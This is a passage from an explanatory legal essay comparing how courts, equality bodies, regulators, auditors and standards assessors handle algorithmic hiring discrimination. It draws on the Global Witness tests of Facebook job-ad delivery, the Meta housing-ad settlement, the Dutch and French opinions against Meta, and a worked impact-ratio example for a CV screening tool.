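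Courts' greatest advantage over most other adjudicators is that they let an opponent try to discredit the evidence. The police figures in *Bridges* might have looked adequate in an audit report, but they were of little use once somebody considered who was missing from them. Cross-examination can expose similar weaknesses in an expert's evidence.

A judgment can also help people who were not in the case. *Bridges* binds lower courts in England and Wales, so every police force there has a reason to test its software. The Workday ruling on agents has less authority because a decision by one federal district judge does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

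The main drawback is cost. If a statistical study costs $300,000, an applicant who could recover $10,000 has no good reason to pay for it alone, but 1,000 applicants could share it for $300 each. Certification may therefore decide a case in practice. If Lin breaks up the collective in March 2027, many of its members will probably give up, even if the software did put them at a disadvantage. If she keeps it and also certifies the wider classes, Workday may settle even if it has a good defence, because losing to millions of applicants could be ruinous.

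Delay makes matters worse. A judgment in 2028 does little for an applicant who needs a job this year, and software changes faster than courts decide cases. Workday, for example, bought HiredScore after Mobley sued, and two of the three features now in dispute came from that purchase.

Settlement is often a sensible response to these problems, and in Louis's case it brought changes that a court might not have ordered. But the strongest claims may never produce a judgment, because a company that expects to lose has the most reason to settle. A duty like the one in *Bridges* would be cheaper to enforce. If it applied to private employers, the woman who scored 64 could win by showing that the supermarket had never checked how its tool treated women, without paying for the check herself.

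## The same system before different bodies

An equality body has already applied something close to the duty in *Bridges* to a private company, Meta, over how Facebook distributes job adverts. The US Justice Department and France's Défenseur des droits have dealt with the same delivery system. An advertiser limits the audience, for example to adults in the Netherlands, and chooses an aim, such as clicks on a link. Facebook's algorithm then selects which of those people see the advert. The American case was about housing and the European ones were about jobs, so different outcomes need not contradict each other.

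### The Global Witness experiment

Global Witness, an international campaign group, tested Facebook by paying it to run adverts for real vacancies, first in Britain in 2021 and then elsewhere in 2023. According to the group's *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023), its only targeting requirement was that the adverts go to adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there. Facebook was to show them to the people it thought most likely to click. The Dutch test used nine gender-neutral adverts linked to jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, according to the Curaçao Chronicle.

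Facebook's tool for advertisers then showed how many men and women had seen each advert. Across six countries, 90.9% of the people who saw adverts for mechanic jobs were men, and 78.6% of those who saw adverts for preschool teaching jobs were women, according to Ekklesia, which republished the group's announcement. The British figures below come from Global Witness, and the Dutch figure for mechanics from Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

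| Job | Country | Women's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% |
| Nursery nurse | UK | 95% |
| Psychologist | France | 88% |
| Psychologist | UK | 77% |
| Psychologist | India | 39% |
| Pilot | South Africa | 45% |
| Pilot | France | 25% |
| Pilot | UK | 25% |
| Chef | Netherlands | 21% |
| Mechanic | Netherlands | 4% |
| Mechanic | UK | 4% |

Where Global Witness gave only the men's share, the women's share is the remainder. Duffy and Dotto (2023), in *EU*, report the figures for India and South Africa. They add that a test in Indonesia was hard to use because Facebook could not identify the sex of many viewers.

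### What an outsider can learn from the figures

The argument rests on comparing adverts with each other. The research group AlgorithmWatch ran a similar test in five countries. *Automated discrimination* says the group expected each advert to reach roughly the same audience, though not equal numbers of men and women, because it had not targeted anyone. If more Dutch women than men used Facebook, that could explain a mostly female audience for the receptionist advert, but not a 96% male one for the mechanic advert. Delivery must therefore have depended in some way on the job advertised.

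If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see the mechanic advert, Facebook showed it to women at about one twenty-fourth of the rate for men.

The experiment can't show why. Facebook might use a person's sex directly, or infer much the same from the pages they read. It might also exaggerate a small difference in behaviour. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women would click on a mechanic advert. If Facebook showed it to everyone, women would be half the audience and a third of those who clicked. An algorithm that showed it only to the people most likely to click could leave out nearly all the women.

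The figures also don't show how many women missed a job they could have done. Researchers at the University of Southern California dealt with part of this problem by advertising pairs of jobs that required the same qualifications, such as delivery driving for two different companies. They still found skewed audiences (MIT Technology Review, *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*, 2021).

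Few AI systems are as easy to test from outside as Facebook's advertising system, which anyone can test by buying an advert. An employee, for example, can't run the software that an employer uses to choose whom to dismiss. In 2026 workers sued Meta, alleging that it had used discriminatory AI tools to select people for layoffs. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) presents proof as their main difficulty.

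### The American settlement on housing adverts

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts and settled the case at the same time. It alleged that the people who saw an advert differed by sex and race from the people eligible to see it. Meta agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to narrow the difference. The outside reviewer measured it with a statistic called Earth Mover's Distance, which for groups like these comes down to:

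variance = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

The sum includes all the groups. If women are 50% of the eligible audience and 43% of the people who see the advert, the variance is 7%. If half of the eligible adults in the Netherlands were women, Global Witness's receptionist advert would have had a variance of 47%.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the targets in January 2023 in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less in 91.7% of the covered adverts for sex and in 81.0% for estimated race or ethnicity. These targets are unusually easy to check, but they allowed nearly a fifth of the covered adverts to exceed the 10% limit for estimated race or ethnicity.

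The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's results with the consent of the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's page on the case lists five reports between June 2023 and December 2024. In the first, Guidehouse verified that Meta had complied from January to April 2023, and it reached the same conclusion for May to August 2024.

Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic much better than it could check Meta's data. It agreed with Meta that 81.3% of one set of adverts had a variance of at most 10% for race, but Meta had supplied the dataset. More detailed data for the period were unavailable, so Guidehouse created synthetic data to supplement its analysis.

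No court decided whether Meta had discriminated. The settlement covered only housing adverts and users in the United States. In a letter on Docket Alarm, the two sides told the judge that the settlement's term would end on 27 June 2026. After that, Meta may keep the system running, but the settlement will no longer require it to do so or to let a reviewer check the results.

### The Dutch and French decisions

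In June 2023, Global Witness and women's rights groups complained to the equality bodies and data protection authorities of the Netherlands and France. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights answered first, on 18 February 2025, in opinion 2025-17.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, which interviewed Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the complainants. But the Institute held that showing job adverts to Dutch users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. It accepted that the experiment created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut.

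The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta on gender. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the concern that using them could promote stereotyping. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, adds that the Institute found Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to take measures to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it did so. A separate claim about age failed.

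This duty goes further than the one in *Bridges*, because Meta has to act on what it finds. It also deals with secrecy better than a demand for source code would, since Meta can count who sees its adverts without publishing anything about the algorithm. However, the opinion is only advisory.

France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and called this indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its distribution of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done.

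The label "indirect" is debatable. The Institute had called Breeze's discrimination indirect because the dating app's algorithm had no information about ethnicity. But Meta admitted that its algorithm could use gender, which would normally point to direct discrimination. The Dutch complainants had asked only about indirect discrimination, which may be why the Institute did not find direct discrimination.

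### Meta's defence and what followed

Meta's usual defence, that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender, doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness set no gender limits on the adverts it ran. Advertisers could previously exclude people by characteristics such as gender and race, as ProPublica revealed in 2016. Facebook then took two and a half years to remove the option for jobs and housing in the United States. By 2023, according to Duffy and Dotto, restrictions applied in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories.

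Facebook's 2021 reply is more relevant. It said that its system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". An adjudicator could accept that as a legitimate aim. But Meta would still have to show that such lopsided audiences were necessary to achieve it, and how likely someone is to click on a job advert is a poor measure of whether they could do the job.

Meta rejected the French decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A fuller copy of the story on LexisNexis quotes the company as saying it was "assessing our options". In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the Dutch opinion a precedent but did not mention any change by Meta in response, which is only weak evidence that Meta made none.

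Other bodies have been slower. In June 2023, Britain's equality commission and privacy regulator were still investigating complaints that Global Witness had made in 2021. In the United States, a group of women truck drivers complained to the EEOC about how job adverts were delivered (Gupta Wessler, *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination*, 2022). In 2025 the agency decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact, which would seriously hinder any part of the truck drivers' complaint that depends on that doctrine.

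### One CV tool before five bodies

The CV tool is a closer case. Suppose it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 255 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is then 0.85, and the gap is statistically significant. Five adjudicators could reach different conclusions from these results without any of them making a mistake.

A standards assessor would compare the results with the tolerance the software firm had chosen. Suppose the draft bias standard is in force and the firm promised a ratio of at least 0.80. Because the firm has to show that the tool is acceptable, the assessor could calculate a 95% lower limit for the ratio:

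lower limit = 0.85 × exp(−1.645 × 0.0725) ≈ 0.754

Here 0.0725 is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. The tool fails because its true ratio could plausibly be below 0.80. It would narrowly pass if the firm had promised only 0.75.

An auditor may have a simpler question to answer. If the supermarket asks whether women passed at a rate at least 80% of men's between January and March, she can correctly answer yes without allowing for sampling error, because she has counted everyone who applied in those months. In New York she would report the ratio and would not have to say whether it was acceptable.

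An equality body could find the overall figures inconclusive. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice thought that a gap of 8.5 percentage points did not on its face show a considerable difference, and the gap here is only 4.5. The applicant would do better to challenge the ten-point penalty for career breaks, with evidence that women take more of them. The supermarket could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software firm. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers that they are responsible when a recruitment algorithm discriminates, even when the discrimination is unintended.

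A data protection authority could find that software alone rejected the applicant, or that nobody gave her a proper explanation. Either could be a breach even if the tool treated men and women alike, so the authority may never consider the ratio. A market surveillance authority could look at bias under the AI Act, but only once the duties for hiring tools apply.

In an American court, the applicant would rely on the significant gap and the supermarket on a ratio above 0.80. The judge could accept that there was a disparity and still find for the supermarket if the score measured something the job required. In a European court, the applicant might fail to establish a prima facie case, or the supermarket might have to justify the penalty.

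| | Standards assessor | Auditor | Equality body | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | The software firm | Whoever orders the audit | The applicant or a campaign group | The applicant or the regulator | The applicant |
| Access to evidence | The firm's documents and tests | Whatever the client and vendor provide | Both sides' evidence, and in France a power to obtain information | Documents on demand, sometimes inspections | Disclosure, except of privileged material |
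| Burden and standard of proof | The firm must show that it meets the standard's criteria | Neither side has a burden, and the auditor needs enough evidence for the promised assurance | The applicant raises a reasonable suspicion, then the supermarket must rebut it | The regulator must establish a breach, but the supermarket must be able to show GDPR compliance | The applicant in the US, on what is more likely than not; in the EU the burden shifts after a prima facie case |
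| Possible finding | The tool is within the declared tolerance | The ratio was 0.85 | The career-break penalty is indirect discrimination | The applicant was owed an explanation | The supermarket is liable |
| Force | May support a presumption of conformity | None on its own | Advisory in the Netherlands and France | Orders and fines, subject to appeal | Binding on the parties, subject to appeal |
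| Time taken | Depends on the firm | Depends on the contract | 20 months (Dutch) and 28 months (French) for Facebook | 19 months for ChatGPT, about six years for Uber | No finding after almost four years in *Mobley* |

The times are from individual cases and are not averages. A regulator can act much faster in an emergency, as Italy's did when it blocked ChatGPT within ten days of the bug.

### Is a certificate or a clean audit a defence?

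Neither the presumption of conformity nor a certificate is a complete defence. The presumption helps a company argue that it complies with the AI Act, but it doesn't settle a claim under discrimination law. Under Article 42 of the GDPR, certification does not reduce a company's responsibility to comply, although Article 83 lets an authority take an approved certificate into account when it decides on a fine. A certificate for good management is also irrelevant in a disparate impact case, because an employer can be liable without having been careless.

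A clean audit is better evidence if it measured the practice under dispute. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a written test that Connecticut state employees had to pass to be considered for promotion. About 54% of the black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white ones. The state then chose from those who passed, promoting 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. An audit of the promotions would have found nothing against black candidates, but the Court held that the promotion figures were no defence to a claim about the test. The supermarket has the same problem if its audit covers only overall pass rates and the applicant is challenging the deduction for career breaks.

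### Does an equality body's opinion bind a court?

Findings by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Défenseur des droits do not bind the courts. A Dutch judge may disagree with the Institute but would be expected to explain why. The Défenseur des droits says that its decisions are not binding because it is not a court, and that its submissions are meant to inform judges. The judges, the parties or the Défenseur itself can initiate a submission, which becomes public only after the court has ruled.

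In one such case, campaign groups challenged an algorithm used by France's family benefits agency at the country's highest administrative court, and the Défenseur des droits, an equality body, made submissions. According to La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups, the agency responded to both in January 2026 and continued to defend the secrecy of its source code. An equality body's view may strengthen a case considerably, but the other side can still contest all of it.

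If a Dutch woman sued Meta over job adverts, the Institute's opinion would help her mostly through the evidence behind it, including Meta's acknowledgement about gender data. She could also cite the French decision, but both cases began with Global Witness's research, so a flaw in its method could weaken both opinions. Together they should count for less than two findings from separate investigations.

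The American settlement might give her more practical help, although it concerned housing and did not find that Meta discriminated. Meta built a system to bring the audience that sees an advert closer to the audience eligible to see it, and the Justice Department concluded that this would substantially reduce the differences between them. Meta would therefore have trouble arguing in a European court that there is no less discriminatory way to deliver adverts, though it could still say that the system works less well for jobs.

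Regulators and courts can also disagree about the same facts. In a Hungarian case in 2023, a shareholder wanted recordings of a company meeting. The data protection authority rejected his complaint, but a civil court found that the company had infringed his right of access. The Court of Justice held that people may use both routes at the same time and independently, and left it to member states to prevent contradictory decisions from weakening people's rights. The rejected applicant could therefore complain to the data protection authority about the missing explanation and also sue over it. If the authority rejected her complaint, the supermarket could show the judge that decision, but EU law would not automatically require the judge to follow it.
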